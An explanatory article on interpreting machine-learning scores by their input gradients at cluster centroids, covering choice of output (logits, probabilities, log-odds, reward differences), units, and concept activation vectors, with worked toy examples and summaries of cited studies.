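# Explaining a learned score by its gradients at cluster centroids: what input gradients can and cannot show

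## What the gradient of a score at a cluster centroid tells you

Many machine-learning models turn an input into a single number. A bank's model estimates the probability of default from a loan application, a hospital's model estimates the risk of death from a patient's record, and a reward model (a model trained, usually on human preferences, to score another model's behaviour or answers) rates the quality of a chatbot's reply. That number is the learned score, f(x), where x is the input, a list of features such as income, age and existing debt. The model may have millions of parameters, and inspecting them one by one rarely explains why one application scores higher than another.

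To explain a score by its gradient, an analyst examines the score's slope with respect to each feature rather than the model's parameters. With clustered data, the analyst calculates these slopes at the centre of each group to find which small changes to the features would raise or lower the score. The result is a short list of effects for each group. For example, more income might lower the predicted risk considerably for young applicants with small loans but hardly change it for older applicants with large loans. No single paper introduced this method, and its parts come from statistics, ecology, chemistry and computer vision.

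### Slopes and gradients

The partial derivative of the score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases and all the others stay fixed. If the partial derivative for income, in thousands of dollars, is −0.02 at some point, then another thousand dollars lowers the score there by about 0.02. Economists call this a "marginal effect". In a linear regression, the partial derivative is the feature's coefficient and is the same everywhere. *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) therefore proposes using partial derivatives to interpret models whose parameters don't correspond one to one with the features.

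The input gradient, g, is the vector of the score's partial derivatives at one point. It points in the direction in which the score climbs fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. The slope in the direction of any vector u of length one is called the directional derivative. It equals the dot product g·u, which multiplies the two vectors feature by feature and adds up the results. Directional derivatives matter because features seldom change one at a time. For example, people who borrow more usually also borrow for longer.

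For a point c and a small step d away from it,

f(c + d) ≈ f(c) + g·d.

Every claim that an analyst draws from a gradient rests on this first-order approximation, which replaces the model near c with a flat sloping surface. For a smooth score, halving the step from c cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so the approximation is very accurate close to c. How far from c it stays accurate depends on how sharply the score curves, which the gradient does not measure.

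### Centroids and the recipe

A cluster is a group of data points that lie close together, and the most common way to find clusters is k-means. The analyst picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts from k provisional centres. It assigns every data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Each final centre is called a centroid, and its value for each feature is the average over the points in its cluster. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centroids, but some starting centres lead to a poor grouping, so analysts usually run the algorithm several times. A centroid need not be a real data point. For example, if home ownership is coded as 1 for owners and 0 for renters, and half the applicants in a cluster own a home, the centroid has a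 value of 0.5, which no applicant has.

Using the score at a cluster's centroid for every point in the cluster is already a crude explanation of the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge explanations of neural networks, describes this as approximating the model by a piecewise constant function, with one value per cluster and jumps at the borders. Adding the gradient at each centroid makes the approximation linear within each cluster, so the explanation also covers how the score varies around the centroid.

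The full recipe runs as follows.

1. Choose the output. A classifier, for instance, offers both a probability and the raw number from which it computes that probability, and the two can have very different slopes at the same point.
2. Choose the input space, meaning the features and their units. Income in dollars has a slope a thousand times smaller than income in thousands of dollars, which is why Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, advise normalising the inputs before comparing slopes.
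3. Choose the points. Here that means clustering the data and taking the centroids.
4. Differentiate. In a neural network, backpropagation (the chain-rule procedure that developers also use in training) gives the whole gradient in one backward pass. With a model that offers nothing but predictions, nudge one feature by a small amount h, divide the change in the score by h, and do the same for each of the others.
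5. Name the directions: put the largest entries of the gradient, with their signs, into words such as "more income, less debt".
6. Test the words by changing inputs in the way they suggest and checking that the score moves as predicted, for real members of the cluster as well as at its centre.

### An example with two clusters

The score f = x1·x2 is about the simplest function with an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Its gradient at (x1, x2) is (x2, x1). Suppose the data form two tight clusters of equal size, A and B, with centroids at (1, 2) and (1, −2).

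| Point | Score | Gradient | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid of A, (1, 2) | 2 | (2, 1) | More x1, and half as strongly more x2 |
| Centroid of B, (1, −2) | −2 | (−2, 1) | Less x1, and half as strongly more x2 |
| Overall mean, (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | More x2; x1 seems to have no effect |

An analyst who looked only at the overall mean would strike x1 off the list, although x1 has the steeper slope in both clusters. Averaging the gradients of A and B does no better, since the 2 and the −2 cancel and (0, 1) comes out again. This cancellation is the reason for using clusters at all. (The overall mean is also an odd place to ask the question, because no data lie near it.)

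From the centroid of A, a step of 0.1 in both features raises the score to 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31, close to the 2.3 given by the gradient's linear approximation. A step of 1 in both raises the score to 6, but the approximation gives 5. Raising x1 and lowering x2 by equal amounts still raises the score at first, because the directional derivative is (2 − 1)/√2, or about 0.71. The gradient at A predicts the score at B exactly (2 − 4 = −2) but gives the wrong sign for the score's slope in x1 there. A gradient that correctly predicts another cluster's scores can therefore still mislead someone trying to change them.

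### Where the idea comes from

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues gave gradient explanations their modern form in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). For a two-class model, they defined the explanation vector of an input as the gradient, at that input, of the model's probability for the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. The vector points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest.

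One of their demonstrations used 150 iris flowers and a classifier that separates the species *versicolor* from two others. The classifier uses a nearest-neighbour vote, which has no useful slopes, so they fitted a smooth approximation and differentiated that. Larger petals make a flower look more like *versicolor* if it is *Iris setosa*, but less like it if it is *Iris virginica*. The slope for petal size therefore reverses between two groups with the same label, as the slope of x1 does between A and B.

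In a larger test, Baehrens and colleagues trained a model to predict whether chemicals cause mutations in DNA. They used 2,000 compounds, each described by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed explanation vectors for another 4,512. Nine of ten substructures that chemists know to be harmful had positive slopes. One of the nine, the epoxide group, raised the predicted risk in almost all the non-steroids that contained it, but its slope among steroids was just below zero. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect. The model was not given this information, and a single ranking across all compounds would have hidden the exception. However, the grouping in this case came from chemistry, and k-means might not have put the steroids together.

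Splitting the data into clusters adds little when a single average gradient reproduces almost all of a model's decisions. Hechtlinger trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative by the words they contain, averaged its gradient over 25,000 test reviews, and used the resulting vector as a linear classifier. This classifier gave the same label as the network for 24,907 of them.

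Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same calculation to photographs. They took a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, computed the slope of one class's score with respect to every pixel, and displayed the absolute values as an image, called a saliency map. Bright spots mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these spots to coincide with the object in the picture, and to a fair degree they did. In a 2013 competition, they used the maps and some colour matching to draw boxes around objects, and got 46.4% of test images wrong. The winner got 29.9% wrong, but had trained on object locations, which the saliency method did not use. Absolute values discard the sign, so a saliency map shows where the score is sensitive but not whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower it. Explanations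 at centroids need the sign, so they are closer to explanation vectors than to saliency maps.

Reporting slopes at chosen points is an older practice that comes from statistics. Analysts of nonlinear models report marginal effects at the sample mean or at representative values, as *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) explains. Ecologists had been probing neural networks by moving one input from its minimum to its maximum while holding the rest at fixed levels, such as everything at its 20th percentile. In 2018 Beck offered k-means cluster centres as the fixed levels instead, in the software package *NeuralNetTools*. Beck explains in the documentation page *Conduct a sensitivity analysis of model responses in a neural network* that features vary together, so holding them all at the same level can describe a case that hardly ever occurs. This method is very close to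 the recipe above, except that it traces a whole curve through each centre, while the gradient gives only the slope at the centre itself. Pizarroso and colleagues would drop the clusters and differentiate at every data point, because they say clustering loses information.

People keep rediscovering the idea of using input gradients to interpret a model. Pizarroso and colleagues cite derivative-based studies of neural networks from the mid-1990s, yet in 2016 Hechtlinger called the idea "seemingly trivial" and reported finding no earlier use of it for interpretation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate saliency and related methods as helpful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient on their own for learning how a model computes its answer.

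### Three questions that look alike

Readers of a gradient explanation tend to confuse three questions: how the score would respond to a small change in the input at the centroid, why the score has its value there, and which features are associated with the outcome in the world.

The gradient at a centroid shows only how the score responds to small changes from that point. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters in a row, with the middle one the only one in its class. The probability of that class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though a long enough move to the left or right would change the class. They suggest using the second derivatives in such a case, which reveal the axis that matters but don't distinguish between the two directions along it. This is a problem for explanations at centroids because a good classifier's confidence is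 often highest in the middle of a cluster.

Explaining why the score has its present value is a different task from explaining what would change it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", when the viewer may have wanted to know what makes it a car. Answering the viewer's question requires a baseline, a reference input for comparison. In a linear model, a feature's share of the score is its coefficient times its difference from the baseline, so a feature with a steep slope gets no credit if it is at its baseline value. Attribution methods generalise this by giving each feature a number meant to represent its part in a prediction. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up slopes along a path from the baseline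 to the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that plain gradients lack completeness, meaning that they need not sum to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score.

In the toy example, the score at A is 4 higher than at the baseline, the centroid of B. All of that difference comes from x2, because x1 equals 1 at both points. Yet x1 ranks above x2 in the gradient at A, so x1 is the better feature to change first to raise the score from A, even though it doesn't explain why A outscores B.

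The gradient is a property of the model f, and its calculation does not use the real-world outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows that a feature can have a large slope while being statistically unrelated to what the model predicts. For example, a model may use age only to correct blood pressure for its normal rise over a lifetime, which makes age a suppressor variable. *Feature salience* (2026) describes the contrary belief, that highlighted features must be informative about the outcome, as widespread among developers and users of attribution methods.

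The gradient shows even less about causes. It may correctly indicate that a higher income would lower an applicant's predicted risk of default, but it doesn't show whether a raise would make that person more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. If a disease produces a symptom and the model uses the symptom to detect the disease, treating the symptom will lower the score but may leave the disease unchanged.

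## Choosing which output to differentiate

A classifier computes several numbers on the way to its answer, and any of them can serve as the score. The last layer of the network produces one raw number for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)].

During training, a loss function (usually −log p for the correct class) turns the probability into a penalty. At the same centroid, the gradients of these quantities can differ a hundredfold in size, and the logit's gradient can point in the opposite direction from the probability's. Most explanation research differentiates the logit, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which uses the log-probability instead.

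### How confidence shrinks a probability's gradient

With two classes, the difference between the logits equals the log-odds, z = log[p/(1 − p)]. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and by the chain rule

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇z,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. The loss for the same class, −log p, has the gradient −(1 − p) ∇z. Both are the log-odds gradient times a factor that depends only on the model's confidence.

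| Log-odds | Probability | Size of factor for the probability | Size of factor for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment, and an extra $10,000 of income adds 0.5 to the log-odds for every applicant. The probability's slope per $10,000 is 0.125 in a borderline cluster at log-odds 0, but about 0.0012 in a safe cluster at log-odds 6. An analyst who compares these slopes will report that income matters a hundred times less for safe applicants. This is true of how far the predicted probability would move, but not of how the model uses income, which is the same in both clusters.

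The factor is the same for every feature, so it can't change the signs or the ranking of features at a single centroid. It only distorts comparisons between centroids. Switching to the log-odds doesn't help at a centroid where the probability peaks, because the log-odds peak there too and their gradient is also zero.

The loss gradient approaches zero only where the model is confidently right. As p approaches 1, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the logits vanishes in proportion to 1 − p, while that of the negative log-odds stays away from zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same contrast for tracing a language model's predictions back to its training documents. The loss also requires a correct label, which a centroid lacks because it is an average of many data points, so the analyst has to choose a class and report the choice.

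### Adding the same function to every logit

The raw logit seems to avoid the problem of confidence, but its gradient can change arbitrarily without affecting the model's predictions, which is a worse problem. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities, predictions and loss stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g, where g can be any differentiable function.

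For example, suppose a loan model has the logits −x for default and x for repayment, where x is income. Adding 3x to both gives 2x and 4x. The default logit now rises with income, but the predicted probability of default falls with income exactly as before. If we instead added five times the applicant's age to both logits, age would look like the dominant feature, even though the model's probabilities don't depend on it.

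The difference between two logits is immune, because g cancels:

(z_a + g) − (z_b + g) = z_a − z_b = log(p_a/p_b).

In the loan model, the default logit minus the repayment logit is −2x in every version. Many two-class models produce only one raw output. If the model converts that output to a probability by the formula for p above, the output is already the log-odds and is safe to differentiate. Differentiating a single logit can mislead when the model has one logit per class.

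Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out this consequence of the softmax and concluded that a single logit's gradient may reveal nothing about how a model tells classes apart. Yet logit gradients of ordinary networks often highlight sensible parts of a picture. They propose that this happens because a logit also behaves like the logarithm of a density. On this reading, the gradient of the "dog" logit points towards inputs the model treats as more typical of dogs, whether or not they are less typical of cats.

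Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained some networks so that this implicit density matched the data better, and another so that it matched worse. Then they deleted the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured the loss of accuracy. The better-matched networks lost less accuracy. Their gradients also identified the irrelevant pixels of an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This result fits the density explanation and makes it harder to read a logit gradient as an account of one particular model's decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

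Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network that exploits the shift. They took VGG19, a standard image classifier, summed the activations in the upper left corner of its last pooling layer, and added 10 times that sum to every logit. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image. They applied Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients to produce a heatmap, to images of a football, a maze and a dog. The heatmaps computed from logits all moved to the upper left corner, while those computed from probabilities didn't move. Further training wouldn't repair the altered network, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term and so no gradient flows back through it. The paper demonstrates this on only a few images, but the algebra guarantees that the heatmaps computed from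 probabilities don't change.

Training does not constrain g, the shift added equally to every logit, so two training runs could end with the same probabilities but different logit gradients, even if nobody tampered with either model. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that the raw logit of the predicted word in GPT-2, an early language model, is around −100, so a method whose credits must add up to the logit explains an arbitrary offset. Its remedy is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, or to use a logit difference where there is a natural alternative answer.

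Outputs unaffected by the shift still have gradients that are fragile in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to a loss hardly changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. They also warn that where the loss gradient is near zero, noise left over from training can easily outweigh it.

### More than two classes

With many classes, the probability's gradient is

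∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c) [∇z_c − Σ α_s ∇z_s],

where the sum runs over the rival classes s, and α_s = p_s/(1 − p_c) is each rival's share of the remaining probability. The expression in square brackets is the gradient of the log-odds of class c against all the others together. It doesn't shrink with confidence as the probability's gradient does, and g cancels because the shares add up to one.

Wang and Wang proposed this bracket as a "weighted contrast" explanation in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. Using nine image classifiers, they shifted the pixels of each image slightly along different gradients. Following the logit's gradient raised the logit, while following either the weighted contrast or the difference between the logits of the target class and its strongest rival raised the probability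 and the accuracy. Subtracting the unweighted average over all the other classes gave much the same results as using the raw logit. Centring on the average removes the arbitrary shift, but with hundreds of classes it mostly subtracts classes with very low probability.

In another experiment, Eriksson and colleagues used bird photographs for which the classifier gave its second choice a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the regions that a Grad-CAM heatmap marked as favouring the second choice. The second choice's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with heatmaps computed from logits, and to 0.759 with heatmaps computed from probabilities.

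### Logits against probabilities in practice

Benchmarks disagree on whether it is better to differentiate logits or probabilities. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained image classifiers to switch to a chosen class whenever a hidden trigger appears, so a good explanation should mark the trigger. Plain gradients located the trigger better when computed from logits, but when the marked pixels were used to repair the image, the better output for plain gradients varied by dataset. Methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline did better with logits on both tests. However, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that switching its own path method from probabilities to logits worsened the method's benchmark score in all nine combinations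 of dataset and classifier. These benchmarks measure different things, and neither tests whether a slope at a centroid predicts the effect of a small change in the input.

The choice of output affects which inputs rank as most important. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used integrated gradients to rank the prompt words by how much they accounted for each generated word in a language model's answers to 120 questions, changing only the output being differentiated. The rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability.

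The disagreement behind that last figure has to come from the path along which integrated gradients adds up slopes. At any one point, the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so the two gradients rank the inputs in the same order. Along a path, however, using the gradient of p gives more weight to the points where p is high, which can change the ranking. The same effect arises when gradients are averaged over the members of a cluster, but not when they are taken only at the centroid.

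The usual argument for logits is that the softmax's gradient vanishes for highly confident predictions. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for instance, attributes logits partly for this reason. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, but concede that methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits. For a gradient at a centroid, using the log-odds or a logit difference avoids this compromise, since neither depends on g and the softmax doesn't flatten either.

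### Rewards learned from comparisons

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B, given prompt x, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])),

where r is the reward. Only the difference enters, so adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two rewards that differ in this way as equivalent. It also shows that they lead to the same optimal policy (the same way of answering) when developers use them to fine-tune a language model in the usual way.

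The comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's slopes on prompt features. If the score rises as prompts become more technical, the rise may come entirely from c(x). Slopes on answer features are unaffected, because c(x) stays constant when only the answer changes. An analyst can still study the prompt's effect by differentiating the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, for example to find out whether a careful answer's lead over a quick one grows as the prompt becomes more technical. When clusters contain prompt–answer pairs, their slopes on answer features are comparable, but the gap between two centroids' scores may come entirely from differences in c(x).

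Training on ratings is different, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise*. A model that must predict that an answer deserves 3 out of 4 is penalized for a wrong offset, so its prompt slopes have at least some basis in the data. Comparing answers to different prompts would also constrain the offset, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons.

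An offset that training leaves free may still carry information. In six reward models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that 34% to 64% of the variation in scores lay between prompts. In human ratings of the same data, the share was about zero. But on another dataset, where human ratings do vary between prompts, they subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate answers, and kept the top 30% of all answers. Subtracting the average made the selected answers less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So a reward's slope on a prompt feature may reflect something real, but an analyst needs outside ratings to show it.

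### Potential shaping

Rewards for agents that act step by step have another freedom. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and let the discount factor γ, a number below one, make later rewards count for less. Potential shaping replaces the reward with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state. Over an episode, the Φ(s′) that one step adds cancels against the Φ(s) that the next step subtracts. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and no policy can change where it starts. (If episodes end, Φ must be zero at the end.) All policies keep their order, so the optimal policy is the same.

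Potential-based shaping can change a reward's gradient without changing the best policy. Suppose an endless task on a short track gives a reward of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, so the reward's slope is zero away from that end. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a potential Φ equal to −10 times the position, the shaped reward's slope with respect to the next position is −9. Someone reading this gradient would conclude that the designer wants the agent to go left, but the best policy is still to go right.

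Logit differences have no exact counterpart here, because Φ varies from state to state. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) suggest simplifying the reward before interpreting it. They represent Φ with a small neural network and adjust the network to make R′ as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The method needs only the reward's values, so it works on a black-box reward function.

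In a 10 × 10 grid with a reward at a single goal square, Jenner and Gleave added several kinds of shaping to the reward, including random values, and the procedure recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from data stayed noisy even after simplification, which suggests that shaping wasn't their only problem. For readers of gradients, Jenner and Gleave propose choosing Φ to make as many slopes as possible zero, but they didn't test this. The simplified reward is still one of many equivalent rewards, so a report should name the measure of simplicity used to choose it.

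### A rule for choosing

Some changes to the score leave the model's predictions, or the behaviour it rewards, unchanged. An output whose gradient depends on such changes is unsuitable, and the choice among the remaining outputs depends on the question being asked.

| Question | What to differentiate |
|---|---|
| How far would the predicted probability move from here? | The probability |
| What favours class c, on a scale comparable across clusters? | The log-odds of c against the rest |
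| What separates class a from class b? | The difference of their logits |
| Which small changes would make the model's error worse? | The loss, with the assumed label stated |
| What makes an answer to this prompt score higher? | The reward, on answer features only |
| How does the prompt affect which answer wins? | The difference of two answers' rewards |
| What does a step-by-step reward encourage? | A simplified equivalent reward |

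The table omits the raw logit of a single class in a multi-class model. An analyst who has all the logits can derive any of the table's first four outputs from them with almost no extra computation.

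## Choosing the input space and naming the directions in it

A gradient depends on how the input is represented as well as on the output. An analyst can differentiate with respect to the original features, an embedding, or the activations of one of the network's layers. The original features have names, but changing their units can reverse their ranking by gradient size. Embeddings and activations often have thousands of unnamed dimensions, so the analyst also has to work out what a direction in them means.

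### Units and distance

Multiplying a feature by a factor divides its slope by that factor. Suppose that at the centroid of a cluster of loan applicants, the log-odds of repayment rise by 0.05 for each extra $1,000 of income and by 0.02 for each extra year of age. The gradient is (0.05, 0.02) if income is measured in thousands of dollars, so income seems to matter more. Measuring income in dollars changes the gradient to (0.00005, 0.02), which makes age seem to matter far more.

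The steepest direction also depends on the units. With income in thousands of dollars, the gradient points towards an extra $2,500 of income per extra year of age. With income in dollars, it points towards an extra quarter of a cent per year. Both are correct because "steepest" means the fastest rise per unit of distance, and one unit of income is $1,000 in the first case and $1 in the second. More generally, if the squared length of a change d is dᵀMd, where the matrix M sets how much each feature counts, the steepest direction is M⁻¹g, where g is the gradient. A report that gives a steepest direction should therefore state the units.

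The predicted effect of a particular change doesn't depend on the units. An extra $1,000 and an extra year together add 0.07 to the log-odds either way. In general, if the new coordinates are x′ = Ax for an invertible matrix A, a change d becomes Ad and the gradient g becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀg, so their dot product stays the same.

To compare features with different units, analysts usually multiply each slope by the feature's standard deviation, calculated either over all the data or only within the cluster. Suppose the cluster contains low-income applicants of all ages. Income has a standard deviation of $40,000 overall but $5,000 in the cluster, while age has one of 15 years in both. Switching from the overall to the within-cluster standard deviation then divides income's scaled slope by eight and leaves age's unchanged.

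| Slope measured per | Income | Age |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, or year | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| $1, or year | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| Overall standard deviation | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation within the cluster | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The overall standard deviation applies the same scale to every cluster, so it suits comparisons between clusters. However, a $40,000 raise would take most of these applicants far outside their cluster. The standard deviation within the cluster shows which feature separates its members' scores more, but it gives little weight to the features that define the cluster, because members have similar values for them. It's safest to report the raw slope and both standard deviations.

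Units also affect the clusters, because k-means minimises distances. With income in dollars and age in years, k-means would group the applicants almost entirely by income.

### Features, embeddings and activations

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a network uses to represent a text or an image, so that similar inputs have similar numbers. Clusters of embeddings usually make more sense than clusters of raw pixels. But a score has a gradient with respect to an embedding only if the model computes the score from that embedding. Otherwise the analyst has to train a second model to predict the score from the embedding, and the gradient describes the second model.

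A layer's activations are the numbers it passes to the next layer. Any layer splits the model into two parts, f(x) = h(a(x)), where a computes the activations and h computes the score from them. The gradient of h reflects only what the model does after that layer. Multiplying it by Jᵀ gives the gradient with respect to the original features, where J is the matrix containing the slope of each activation with respect to each input feature.

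The scale of activations varies greatly between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared layers at similar depths in three language models. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A step of length one is therefore huge in LLaMA and negligible in Gemma, so the paper scales each step to a fraction of the activation vector's length.

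### When the score is linear in the chosen space

Many models end with a linear layer, f = w·z + b, where z is the last layer of activations. Standard image classifiers compute their logits this way, and most reward models compute their scores this way from a language model's final activations. In these models, the gradient with respect to z is w at every point, including every centroid, so clustering adds nothing to it.

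If the output is a probability over two classes, its gradient has the same direction at every cluster, and only its length varies, through the factor p(1 − p). With more classes, the gradient of the log-odds of class c against the rest is w_c − Σ α_s w_s, where the sum runs over the other classes and α_s is class s's share of their total probability. Dogs that the model might confuse with wolves can therefore have a different gradient from dogs that it might confuse with cats. Some models also scale z to length one before the linear layer. The gradient with respect to the unscaled z is then (w − (w·ẑ)ẑ)/‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the length of z and ẑ = z/‖z‖, so it varies from point to point.

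To find out how the model's behavior differs between clusters, an analyst should differentiate with respect to an earlier layer or the original features. The gradient there is Jᵀw, and J can change from one centroid to the next. The analyst can check this quickly by computing the cosine between each pair of centroid gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If every cosine is close to 1, a single direction is enough to describe all the clusters.

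### Concept activation vectors

To name a direction, an analyst can compare it with directions whose meaning is known. The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" logit:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
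2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the directional derivative of the "zebra" logit along this vector.
5. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive. This is the TCAV score.

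Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a misleading result that linked dots to zebras. They also found that 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that a network associated dumbbells with arms.

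A controlled experiment tested TCAV on networks trained on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong. Testing each network without captions showed whether it relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who judged the same question from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

TCAV differentiates a single logit, so a logit difference is safer here too. A centroid has only one derivative, so the analyst should report its size and the share of cluster members whose derivative has the same sign.

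Concept vectors also depend on the examples used to train them. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that the variance of the vector, and of the slope along it, falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score often doesn't fall this way, because the score counts only the signs of the slopes. If the true slope is zero, its estimate may be positive or negative however many examples are used. For stable scores, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many runs with modest N. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, prefer to use all the examples for one vector and replace the sign with a smooth function, so that a slope near zero counts as about half a positive one. At a centroid, reporting the slope itself, with its spread over several runs, avoids the problem.

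More random examples won't correct a poor choice of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which different sets of pictures for the same concept gave vectors with low cosine similarity.

### Reading and writing directions

The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, describe an activation vector as a sum of concept directions, each scaled by the concept's strength. A concept's direction in this sum is its encoding, or writing, direction. Its decoding, or reading, direction is the vector whose dot product with the activations recovers the concept's strength.

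Suppose a layer has two activations, h = a(1, 0) + n(1, 1), where a is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated noise. The writing direction is (1, 0). The reading direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the noise and leaves a. If the score is the second activation, the concept has no effect on the score, and the slope along the writing direction is correctly zero. But the slope along the reading direction, scaled to length one, is −0.71, so an analyst who used that direction would report that the concept lowers the score.

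Standard TCAV is open to this error because it uses a linear classifier, which finds a reading direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) built a similar two-dimensional example in which the model ignored the concept. The slope along the classifier's vector depended on the angle of the noise, but the slope along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept was zero at every angle. They recommend using this mean difference instead. They then tested three networks on artificial birds, where each species had a single defining part that the networks had to use. The mean difference gave the most extreme possible TCAV score for all three networks, but the classifiers' vectors did so for only one.

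The mean difference also solves the problem of units. When Pahde and colleagues multiplied one feature by 1,000, the classifier's weight on it shrank and its vector turned away from the concept. Classifier weights respond to a change of units as gradients do, while the mean difference responds as changes in the input do. The quantity

g·(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, is therefore the same in any units, provided that nobody rescales the mean difference to length one. It estimates how much the score would change if the activations moved by the average difference that the concept makes. The weakness of the mean difference is that it includes everything that goes along with the concept in the examples. If most of the striped things are outdoors, it partly measures the effect of being outdoors.

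Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions between a classifier-like vector and the mean difference in three language models. They used each direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model by adding it to the activations. They compared steering effects at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best detectors ranked an example with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the mean difference. For truthfulness, however, steering with a direction near the best detector had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference. Across ten depths in each model, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 cases.

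The best layer for detection can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that detection worked best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20 in a model that handles text, images and sound. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) finds that the dimensions language models use to read a concept barely overlap with those they use to write it. High detection accuracy is therefore a poor reason to choose a layer or a direction for explaining a score.

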